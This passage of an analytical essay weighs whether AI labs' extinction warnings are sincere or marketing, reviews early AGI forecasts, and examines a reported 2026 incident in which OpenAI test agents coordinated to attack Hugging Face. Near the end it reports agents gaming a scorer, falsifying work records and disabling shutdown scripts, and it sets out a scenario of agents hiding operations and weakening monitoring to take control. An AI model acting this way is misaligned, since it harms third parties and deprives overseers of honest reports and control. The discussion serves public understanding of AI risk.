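Critics point to a few specific cases. In 2019 OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 as too dangerous, then released it, and little happened except that people became more curious about the company, according to The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*. In April 2026 Anthropic said its Mythos model was too dangerous for general release because it could find unknown flaws in widely used software, and gave access only to selected companies. Fortune (2026) called fear "pretty effective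 marketing" but said the fear might be justified in this case.

Altman accused Anthropic of the same thing. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* quotes his parody of a company that builds a bomb and then offers to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". He granted that some safety concerns were real. Altman was attacking a competitor, but he also knows better than most people how such warnings work.

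Sam Altman's statements have changed with OpenAI's circumstances. In 2015, when he was looking for people and money to start a laboratory, he called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence. In November 2023, after ChatGPT had become a worldwide success, he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." His 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" does not mention extinction, and the only drawback it specifies is disruption to jobs. This is perhaps the best evidence for the cynical view, because he stopped talking about extinction once OpenAI no longer needed the idea to attract support. But he may instead have changed his mind or acted on legal advice.

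Several of the people who profit most from AI have dismissed the danger. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos called the idea "overhyped" in 2018, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, said in 2023 that AI was just "processing data". If talk of extinction reliably made money, one would expect them to join in. But Amazon and Facebook already had products and profits when their leaders said this, whereas a young company has to persuade investors to fund something that does not exist yet. The claim that the warnings are advertising is therefore more plausible for OpenAI and Anthropic than for the industry as a whole.

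### Rules and rivals

Ng objected mainly to regulation. He told the Australian Financial Review that fear of extinction had become "a weapon for lobbyists" who wanted laws that would damage open-source AI, and SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes him calling proposals to license AI a "massively, colossally dumb idea". If a licence cost $5 million a year, for example, Google could easily pay it, but a group of volunteers would have to stop work.

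Yann LeCun, then at Meta, told Hinton that he and Yoshua Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to protect their business by banning open research. According to VentureBeat, LeCun thought some of the companies' leaders were "genuinely worried" but wrong, and that a superiority complex made them trust only themselves with AI. He did not accuse the leaders of making up the danger. Meta gave its models away at the time, so strict licensing could have hurt it as much as it helped its competitors.

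The lobbying record gives this claim only limited support. In the spring of 2023, executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google asked politicians for limited regulation of AI. The next year, California considered a bill, SB 1047, that would have required safety tests and made large companies legally liable. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note that the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement, helped draft the bill. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. These companies seem to have welcomed regulation in general more than binding rules for themselves. That is a reason to doubt their sincerity, but it does not fit a plan to use fear of extinction to obtain strict laws.

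Companies were also divided about open models. In July 2026, nearly every major technology company signed an open letter urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI, according to The AI Daily Brief. Anthropic did not sign. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic published its own position three days later, saying it had "never advocated for a ban" on models that anyone can download. But it also asked for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Such a crackdown might keep dangerous abilities away from hostile governments, as Anthropic wants, but it would also stop competitors from copying Anthropic's work cheaply.

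Fear of AI can also lead to rules that companies do not want. The journalist Cade Metz writes in his book *Genius Makers* that Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

### What the warnings have cost people

A warning is better evidence of sincerity if the speaker loses something by giving it. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him about $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that people building AI really believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Alexander estimates that Coxon probably gave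 up millions of dollars.

Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, points out that Coxon was 27 and had worked at Anthropic for only four months. That is a good reason not to treat him as an authority on where AI is going, but it does not make his resignation less sincere. However, the decision of some people to give up money and leave is little evidence of the motives of the executives who stay.

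The executives can point to fewer sacrifices. None of the leading companies paused training when asked to in 2023. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Altman said that the incident had forced the company to pause training and was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also quotes him as saying that companies might have to "pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to prepare. A pause costs a company money and delays its work, but any company might stop work after an accident like this, whether or not its leaders fear extinction.

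Alexander's best evidence is Grace's 2024 survey, in which just over half of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment. He says most of them are academics with no connection to a company. Their answers show that the concern does not depend on company money, but they don't show that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders, as Alexander claims. In the interviews by Field, Douglas and Krueger, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

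### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement had 1,134 signatures that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison wrote about it. SmarterX lists Amodei, Legg, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and its former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever among the signatories.

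The employees who signed the statement did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the aim as being able to slow development "if it ever becomes necessary". OpenAI endorsed the statement in similar terms, saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). An employee could therefore sign without wanting any change to the next year's plans.

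The word "dilemma" in the Axios headline helps explain why people who wanted a slowdown went to a government. Suppose two companies each score 3 points if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 1. Each company gains a point by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and score 2 instead of 3. An agreement that somebody can check and enforce would let them slow down together. People could therefore sincerely fear a technology and keep building it, although the same reasoning also gives an excuse to those who simply want to keep building.

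The statement also has a possible cynical explanation. It implies that AI will soon be able to do AI research, which flatters the companies, and an agreement on pace might hold back new competitors as well as the leaders. But a real slowdown would be an expensive way to advertise, because it would delay the products on which the companies' enormous valuations depend. The signatures are better evidence about employees than about the companies, but they don't show what share of employees agreed, since nobody asked them all. The request also does not mention extinction.

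### Companies founded out of fear

The claim that fear of AI helped create the companies is the best supported of the three, and much of the evidence comes from the founders. In his February 2015 post, Altman wanted governments to regulate superhuman AI. He wrote that regulation would ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", because a great deal would depend on the first such machine. A reader who accepted this had a reason to fear AI and a reason to help the right people build it first. Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI ten months later.

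Seymour writes in Jacobin that such fears were "part of the justification" for starting OpenAI as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. He sums up the reasoning as "The risk is the justification", meaning that if conscientious people do not build the technology, worse people will. Transformer is much more sympathetic to people with these fears, and its article *The AI safety movement needs normies* also says that their writings inspired Altman to found OpenAI.

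Amodei followed a similar path. In July 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he mainly worked on safety, in a team that so far consisted of him and Paul Christiano. He feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and hoped they could be made to cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed to OpenAI's executives that laboratories form a coalition and eventually work with an international body like NATO. Hedley later told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to another question: "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

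Amodei, his sister Daniela and about a dozen other former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021. Amodei later said that those who left believed language models would keep improving almost without limit as companies put more computing power into them, and that this also called for strong safeguards. Their belief in safeguards was one reason they left OpenAI, and they based their business plan on the improvement they expected from more computing power.

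One objection is that these people sped up the race they feared. DeepMind found its first backers through the Singularity Summit, OpenAI was a response to DeepMind, and Anthropic was a response to OpenAI. Each new company gave the others another competitor. In 2009 Legg urged SIAI to back several promising AGI teams and then help the most successful one to be safe. Worried people did fund and found several teams, but no outside body had the power to make the leading one safe.

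The founders' defence is that Google and others would have built advanced AI anyway, and that it is better to have cautious people among the leaders. Nobody can know what would have happened without OpenAI. Even if the founders are right, their defence has a weakness, because every competitor can use it and it gives none of them a reason to stop.

Newport considers superintelligence a fairy tale but, like Seymour, thinks the people at these companies are sincere. After talking to sources connected to them, he came to believe that their commitment to "futurist ideas" caused much of their irresponsible behaviour, including the negligence behind the Hugging Face attack. He allows that wanting a successful stock market listing may also have played a part. If he is right, weaker belief in superintelligence among their leaders would make the companies safer.

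### One movement and a few donors

Some scholars have studied the beliefs and institutions behind both the companies and the warnings. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper, and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of these movements hope for a radically improved humanity or a vast future. Gebru and Torres argue that much of the drive to build AGI is rooted in twentieth-century eugenics, which sought to improve the human race through selective breeding. They say that discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among people who want AGI, and that these people use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability. They recommend that researchers build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test properly.

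Brennan asks in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* whether the label "actually tell[s] us anything", and the history gives some reason to doubt that it does. Ray Kurzweil looked forward to the singularity, Eliezer Yudkowsky came to dread it, and Robin Hanson doubted that one machine would ever outpace the rest of the world. Putting all three under one label does not explain why they disagreed about the danger. Others became concerned in different ways. Stuart Russell's argument about machines with the wrong objective does not depend on any view about improving the human race, and Martin Rees helped found an institute on existential risk although he disliked the singularity movement.

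Gebru and Torres mainly explain why people want to build AGI and say much less about whether it would be dangerous. Their advice to build limited systems resembles proposals from people who do fear AGI, such as Eric Drexler, who proposed separate AI services.

Ahmed and colleagues studied the AI safety community's "epistemic culture", meaning how it produces and spreads its ideas. They describe four channels: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* uses their work to argue that this culture now drives much of AI research and policy.

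Funding strengthened the community's influence. MIRI and FHI did nearly all the early spending, and Open Philanthropy later supported Russell's centre, OpenAI and AI Impacts. A few donors could therefore decide which questions people were paid to study full-time. Researchers who thought the whole subject was mistaken had no comparable funding to write detailed criticism, which may be one reason it is scarce.

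At first, the AI safety community had few alternatives to building its own institutions, because most academics would not discuss AGI. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that the community avoided some of academia's faults this way, but perhaps also lost some of academia's strengths. One of those strengths is criticism from people who do not share the community's assumptions.

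Bareis and colleagues looked for such weaknesses in the academic literature. They searched two large databases for papers on existential risk and AI, found 188 after removing duplicates, and kept 81 that were peer-reviewed. They found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims" in these papers, some of which treat loss of control as something that happens when machines become conscious. Few of the papers considered who owns AI systems or what political power the companies have.

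This is a fair criticism of the papers they read, but their selection leaves out much of the field. Their search terms included "existential risk" and "human extinction", which technical researchers often avoided, and much safety research appears at conferences or online. Russell's and Hinton's arguments do not require a machine to be conscious. Bareis and colleagues also credit the circle around Vice President JD Vance with making the concern central to US policy, although Vance has suggested that executives exaggerate the danger for their own benefit.

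### What motives can and cannot show

A speaker's motives affect how much we can learn from a warning. Suppose someone initially believes there is a 10% chance that AI is an existential danger. An executive who profits from alarm might warn of it 90% of the time if the danger were real and 80% if it were not. In 1,000 such cases, 100 would involve a real danger and produce 90 warnings, and the other 900 would produce 720 false warnings. The executive's warning should therefore raise the estimate to only about 11%. A researcher with nothing to gain might warn 60% of the time if the danger were real and 20% if it were not, so the researcher's warning should raise the estimate to 25%.

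If the executive would have given the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning is not evidence, and the estimate stays at 10% rather than falling to zero. Proof that every AI company exaggerates the danger for money would be a good reason to ignore the companies, but it would not weaken Wiener's or Russell's arguments.

When donors fund mostly one side of an argument, readers will see more good papers on that side, even if the other side is right. A lack of published objections is then weaker evidence than usual that the funded side is right, so readers have more reason to examine the arguments themselves or ask people who weren't paid.

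The same reasoning applies to people who reassure the public about AI. Huang sells chips, Zuckerberg sells AI products, and LeCun runs an AI company, so all three would lose money if governments restricted AI. This makes their confidence weaker evidence that AI is safe, but it does not make LeCun's technical arguments wrong.

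## How the early forecasts compare with what happened

The people who warned early about existential risk from AI deserved a more serious hearing than most AI researchers gave them, but their record does not justify trusting their most confident claims. Shane Legg's dates for human-level AI still look reasonable at the end of 2026, but Eliezer Yudkowsky once expected his small team to build a superhuman AI by about 2010.

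Even if the early forecasts got the dates right, that would not show that AI is dangerous. Bostrom wrote that it was "no part of the argument" in his book that a big breakthrough was near, as Dafoe and Russell pointed out in 2016. But critics often dismissed the early proponents for taking the prospect of such a breakthrough seriously at all, so the dates are relevant to how much credit the proponents deserved.

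### The dates

| Forecaster | Forecast | At the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years | 2023 passed without a superhuman intelligence |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | His team's AI surpasses people between 2005 and 2020 | Wrong |
| Legg, 2009 | Human-level AI most likely in 2025, and 90% likely to fall between 2018 and 2036 | Open, though 2025 has passed |
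| Legg, 2011 | A "proto-AGI" within eight years | Mostly right, but over two years late |
| Alexander Kruel's interviewees, 2011–2012 (medians) | Human-level AI: 10% by 2025, 50% by 2035, 90% by 2070 | Open |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2015 | AI "no sooner than 2070" | Open, but Hinton has abandoned it |
| Oren Etzioni's AAAI Fellows, 2016 | Superintelligence: none of the 80 said within 10 years, 7.5% said 10 to 25 years, 67.5% said later and 25% said never | Right about the first 10 years, otherwise open |

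Legg's December 2011 forecast of a proto-AGI is the easiest of his to check, because he described what he meant by the term. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned rather than programmed, and would solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. By the end of 2019 researchers had rudimentary learned systems for each ability, but nobody had combined them. DeepMind's Gato came close in May 2022, with most of these abilities, though not hearing, in a single network.

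Legg's forecast of human-level AI is harder to judge. He explained it at the end of 2009 in a blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. He expected the fastest supercomputers to reach about 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2020, which they did in 2022, and concluded that the main question was now whether anyone could find the right algorithms. He saw hints in neuroscience, where the brain seemed to learn from rewards much as some existing programs did, by repeatedly correcting its predictions of future reward. He guessed that within ten years deep belief networks, an early kind of many-layered neural network, and several related methods would be powerful enough to do the work of the cortex in an AGI. When a reader asked what to study, he recommended papers by Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both began to warn the public about AI in 2023.

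Carl Shulman objected in the comments that such a narrow range of dates needed an explanation of why equally well-informed people disagreed, such as Josh Tenenbaum, an expert on both AI and neuroscience. Legg replied that very few people followed both neuroscience and the prospects for AGI, and that those he had asked mostly agreed with him, though he admitted that his sample was probably biased. Shulman's criticism was fair, and Legg's later answers were less confident. In 2009 he put the chance of a date after 2036 at 10% at most, but in 2011 he told Kruel there was a 10% chance of a date after 2050.

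Legg still gives an even chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects full AGI, which would also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. If he always meant minimal AGI, his date has stayed the same for well over a decade, but if he meant full AGI, it has slipped by several years.

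He had told Kruel that "human level" was a vague term, because a machine would be better than people at some things and worse at others. He also predicted in 2009 that when AGI came, sceptics would deny it. This may prove true, but it also gives him an excuse for a wrong forecast if the sceptics are right.

Kruel's interviewees gave human-level AI a median chance of 10% by 2025. That year passed without agreement that it existed, but this is weak evidence about the forecast's accuracy, because events with a 10% chance usually do not happen. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose one person had said 10% by 2025 and 50% by 2035, and a sceptic had said 1% and 5%. For 2025 their penalties are 0.01 and 0.0001, so the sceptic is barely ahead. The 2035 forecasts will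 affect their scores much more, but may not be settled for another nine years. If human-level AI arrives by then, the penalties will be 0.25 and about 0.90. If it does not, they will be 0.25 and 0.0025.

None of the AAAI Fellows who replied to Etzioni's poll expected superintelligence within ten years, and it had not arrived when that period ended in March 2026. The answer "never" can be disproved but not confirmed, and the same is true of Hinton's forecast until 2070.

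Some sceptics' forecasts failed much sooner. In October 2014, Tomaso Poggio of MIT said that describing the content of an image would be one of the hardest things for a machine to do and would take at least twenty years of new basic research. Google announced a month later that its neural network could write captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top", according to Khatchadourian's profile of Bostrom. Poggio replied that the network only associated objects with words and did not understand what it saw, but he conceded that human intelligence might work the same way, in which case he was wrong.

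Etzioni told Khatchadourian in 2015 that nobody responsible would predict "anything remotely like A.I." within five to ten years. By 2025 millions of people were talking to chatbots, but he could reasonably say that these were not what he meant. The Horvitz and Selman report on the 2009 AAAI panel gave no date by which to check its forecasts. The panel's members doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion or a large-scale loss of control, and neither had happened by the end of 2026.

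Experts still disagree about when to expect AGI. Respondents to Katja Grace's December 2024 survey gave it an even chance of arriving by 2042, fourteen years after Legg's date of 2028. When she asked about occupations instead of tasks, their date was decades later.

### Yudkowsky's early predictions

In 2022 Yudkowsky said publicly that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, and that people could at best "die with dignity". Ben Garfinkel, who took the risk seriously but had criticised parts of the argument for it, responded by examining Yudkowsky's earlier forecasts in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022).

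The oldest forecast was about nanotechnology, which means building machines from individual atoms and molecules. In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that a transformative form of it would arrive "no later than 2010" and would probably lead to human extinction. He wanted superintelligence to come first. As Garfinkel understands it, this was a large part of the reason for founding SIAI.

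In 2001 Yudkowsky expected his team's AI to surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". SIAI sponsored a programming language for this work, called Flare, which according to its documentation would solve problems that no other language realistically could. By about 2005 Yudkowsky had a theory of intelligence that he thought would let a very small team of brilliant people build such an AI. He had softened this view by October 2013. "It doesn't, necessarily, have to be in MIRI's basement," he told Holden Karnofsky that month in a discussion of who might build a safe AI, according to Open Philanthropy.

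Companies developed AI by training neural networks on enormous amounts of data, rather than a few people writing an explicit theory of intelligence into a program. Even the companies' engineers cannot read a system's goals in its code. This made much of SIAI's early technical work less useful, as Legg and Karnofsky had warned it might.

Many mainstream researchers made the same mistake as SIAI and gave up on neural networks before 2012. Legg avoided it, and he was as worried about existential risk as anyone. But SIAI had claimed more foresight than mainstream researchers, and it showed no more than they did about neural networks.

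Garfinkel called his own examples cherry-picked and said that a full review would make Yudkowsky look better. He had not read some of the technical work he criticised, and he thought there was about a 50% chance that he would want to correct something in the post. The 1999 and 2001 predictions are still clear failures. Yudkowsky has disowned his earliest work, but according to Garfinkel, he mainly regretted overlooking how hard it is to make AI safe and did not seem to have drawn a lesson about making confident forecasts.

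### The debate with Robin Hanson

Yudkowsky's best-known forecast comes from a long series of blog posts in late 2008, in which he and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, a scenario they called "foom". They debated the question again in person in 2011.

Yudkowsky imagined "a brain in a box in a basement". A small team would combine published research with a few deep insights of its own to write an AI that could reprogram itself, and an intelligence explosion would follow. When Hanson pressed him on the size of the jump, Yudkowsky suggested that once the AI had developed nanotechnology, economic output could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. At that rate, output would double about every two and a half hours.

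Garfinkel picked out four reasons that Yudkowsky gave for expecting so much from a few insights:

- A person's genetic information takes up less than a gigabyte.
- The brain does not look very complicated next to a computer's operating system.
- Natural selection produced the human mind although it works like a simple algorithm.
- People can do science and chimpanzees cannot, which Yudkowsky attributed to a small difference in the design of their brains.

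These are reasons to think that the recipe for intelligence might be short, but following it could still require a lot of resources. Natural selection took a very long time, and a child needs years of experience to become a capable adult. Hanson thought that Yudkowsky underrated computing power and "content", meaning the data and knowledge that a system contains. Garfinkel judged that Hanson's side better fitted the following decade, when progress required huge amounts of both, although neither had foreseen deep learning.

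Hanson also thought that intelligence consists of many separate skills, but the evidence on this point favours Yudkowsky. In 2015 the machine-learning researcher Tom Mitchell told Khatchadourian that AGI would be very far off if the brain relied on a million evolved tricks, such as one for recognising faces and another for smells, but might be much closer if intelligence needed only a couple of dozen general mechanisms. He added that researchers had already built fairly good computer vision without a million tricks. In 2020, GPT-3 used a single method for many different tasks.

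Nobody can yet say who was right about how fast AI would advance. Garfinkel wrote in 2022 that many people in the field no longer found the arguments for a sudden jump convincing. In September 2026 Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors took the possibility seriously again, but they were thinking of companies with thousands of researchers and vast computing power. A sudden jump at such a company would support Yudkowsky's forecast about speed, but not his idea that it could happen in a basement.

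The 2011 argument between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn had a clearer outcome. Karnofsky described a program that would give advice but not act, and the first version of ChatGPT roughly fit that description. Tallinn replied that somebody would soon make such a program act, and AI companies now sell agents that do. Garfinkel notes that Karnofsky later took the risk seriously and wrote an analysis of why he had once dismissed it.

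### Replies to Garfinkel

One researcher replied that Yudkowsky was probably overconfident but that Garfinkel's post was unfair. He argued that developing a new subject is very different from forecasting the weather, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He said people with clean records had usually made no big claims, often because they had not had the early insights themselves. He would still give Yudkowsky's general view of the problem a lot of weight after correcting for his overconfidence.

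Garfinkel answered that original thinkers don't necessarily give reliable probabilities, and that the first person to take an idea seriously may simply have believed it before there was enough evidence. But he conceded that he had not really shown how to weigh Yudkowsky's originality against his errors, and that his main claim therefore lacked support. He also said he might drop one of his examples, about a mathematical argument for AI risk, after other commenters suggested a more favourable reading.

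Another commenter explained that the exact probability of AI killing everyone would greatly affect which research someone chose to fund. If the probability were 99.99%, preventing a deadly pandemic would affect humanity's survival in only one of every 10,000 possible futures, compared with half of them if it were 50%.

This exchange suggests that AI researchers could have taken Yudkowsky's arguments more seriously without accepting his numbers. In the early 2010s, when he put the chance of doom at around 50%, they could have examined his claim that a capable machine might pursue the wrong goal. They had much less reason to adopt his estimate, and his earlier failures were a good reason not to.

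### What AI agents have done

The early proponents also predicted that advanced systems would pursue a measured goal in ways nobody intended, gather resources and resist being switched off. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented test of the first prediction outside laboratory exercises designed to produce that behavior.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two researchers to OpenAI after the attack, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research joined them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had begun to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI was testing the agents on computer-security tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible, and the agents looked for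 ways to pass anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and less to steal answers. They also tried to falsify records of their work, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers.

To read more than a thousand very long transcripts, the investigators relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. Their data also omitted a small part of the agents' activity. The exact counts are therefore less certain than the general finding about motive, which is based on what many agents wrote while they worked.

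This is close to what Norbert Wiener feared in 1960 and what "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" called reward hacking in 2016. OpenAI wanted to know whether the agents could do the tasks, but many of them tried to raise their scores instead. Unlike the imaginary cleaning robot that switches off its camera, they harmed another company in the process.

The attack fits the prediction about resources less closely. The agents sought information, access and each other's help, all useful for passing the test. The investigators' account of the agents' motive does not suggest that they were accumulating power for other purposes.

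The evidence on self-preservation is mixed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay on the investigation, Cotra reports that some agents volunteered for experiments that might ruin their own chances, and that several of these agents ended their runs early. Instrumental convergence might explain this behaviour, since an agent that cares about a shared project can have a reason to sacrifice itself for it, but a simple survival instinct would not. In 2025 Palisade Research reported that some language models had disabled a shutdown script in laboratory tests to finish their tasks, but critics replied that the instructions had been ambiguous.

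A commenter on Cotra's essay doubted that "rogue agency" was the best description of the attack. The commenter suggested a simpler explanation, that the agents might only have been trying very hard to complete their task, and that sending messages, hiding information and influencing the scorer were useful ways to do it. Stephen Omohundro and Bostrom had described almost exactly this, and neither thought that a machine would need a wish to rebel.

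Another possible explanation is that training had taught the agents to cheat by rewarding them when they got away with it. Companies might be able to correct such a habit by changing the training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says that to find the cause, outside researchers would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. The researchers could also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed.

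### Why this does not make extinction likely

Cotra considers the attack a major warning. She thinks it is "more than 50% of the way" from the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expects that within another six months agents could keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They might then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually take control of its research, while governments and armies come to depend on its systems.

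The July attack is evidence mainly for the beginning of this story, though each stage is conceivable. The agents were trying to fool a scoring program, and they were not very careful to hide from people. One reader asked why OpenAI had not tested them on machines with no internet connection, and Yann LeCun made the same point about bad isolation. Another reader listed possible routes to a takeover and thought most would not be available within six months.

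Strong evidence for one part of the argument can still leave the conclusion uncertain. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that advanced systems will pursue goals their makers did not intend, a 40% chance that such systems would then be powerful enough to overcome human opposition, and a 20% chance that people would then fail to correct them in time. Together these give a 4% chance of catastrophe. If the attack leads that person to raise the first figure to 90%, the total becomes 7.2%. That is a considerable increase, but catastrophe remains unlikely unless the other two figures also rise.

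The attack may change them a little. It showed that agents can achieve more together than alone, and that a leading company can fail to keep them apart. But people discovered it and could study it in detail. Cotra fears that later agents will be better at hiding what they did and that companies may hide the problem. If she is right, a long period without another reported incident would not be good evidence of safety.
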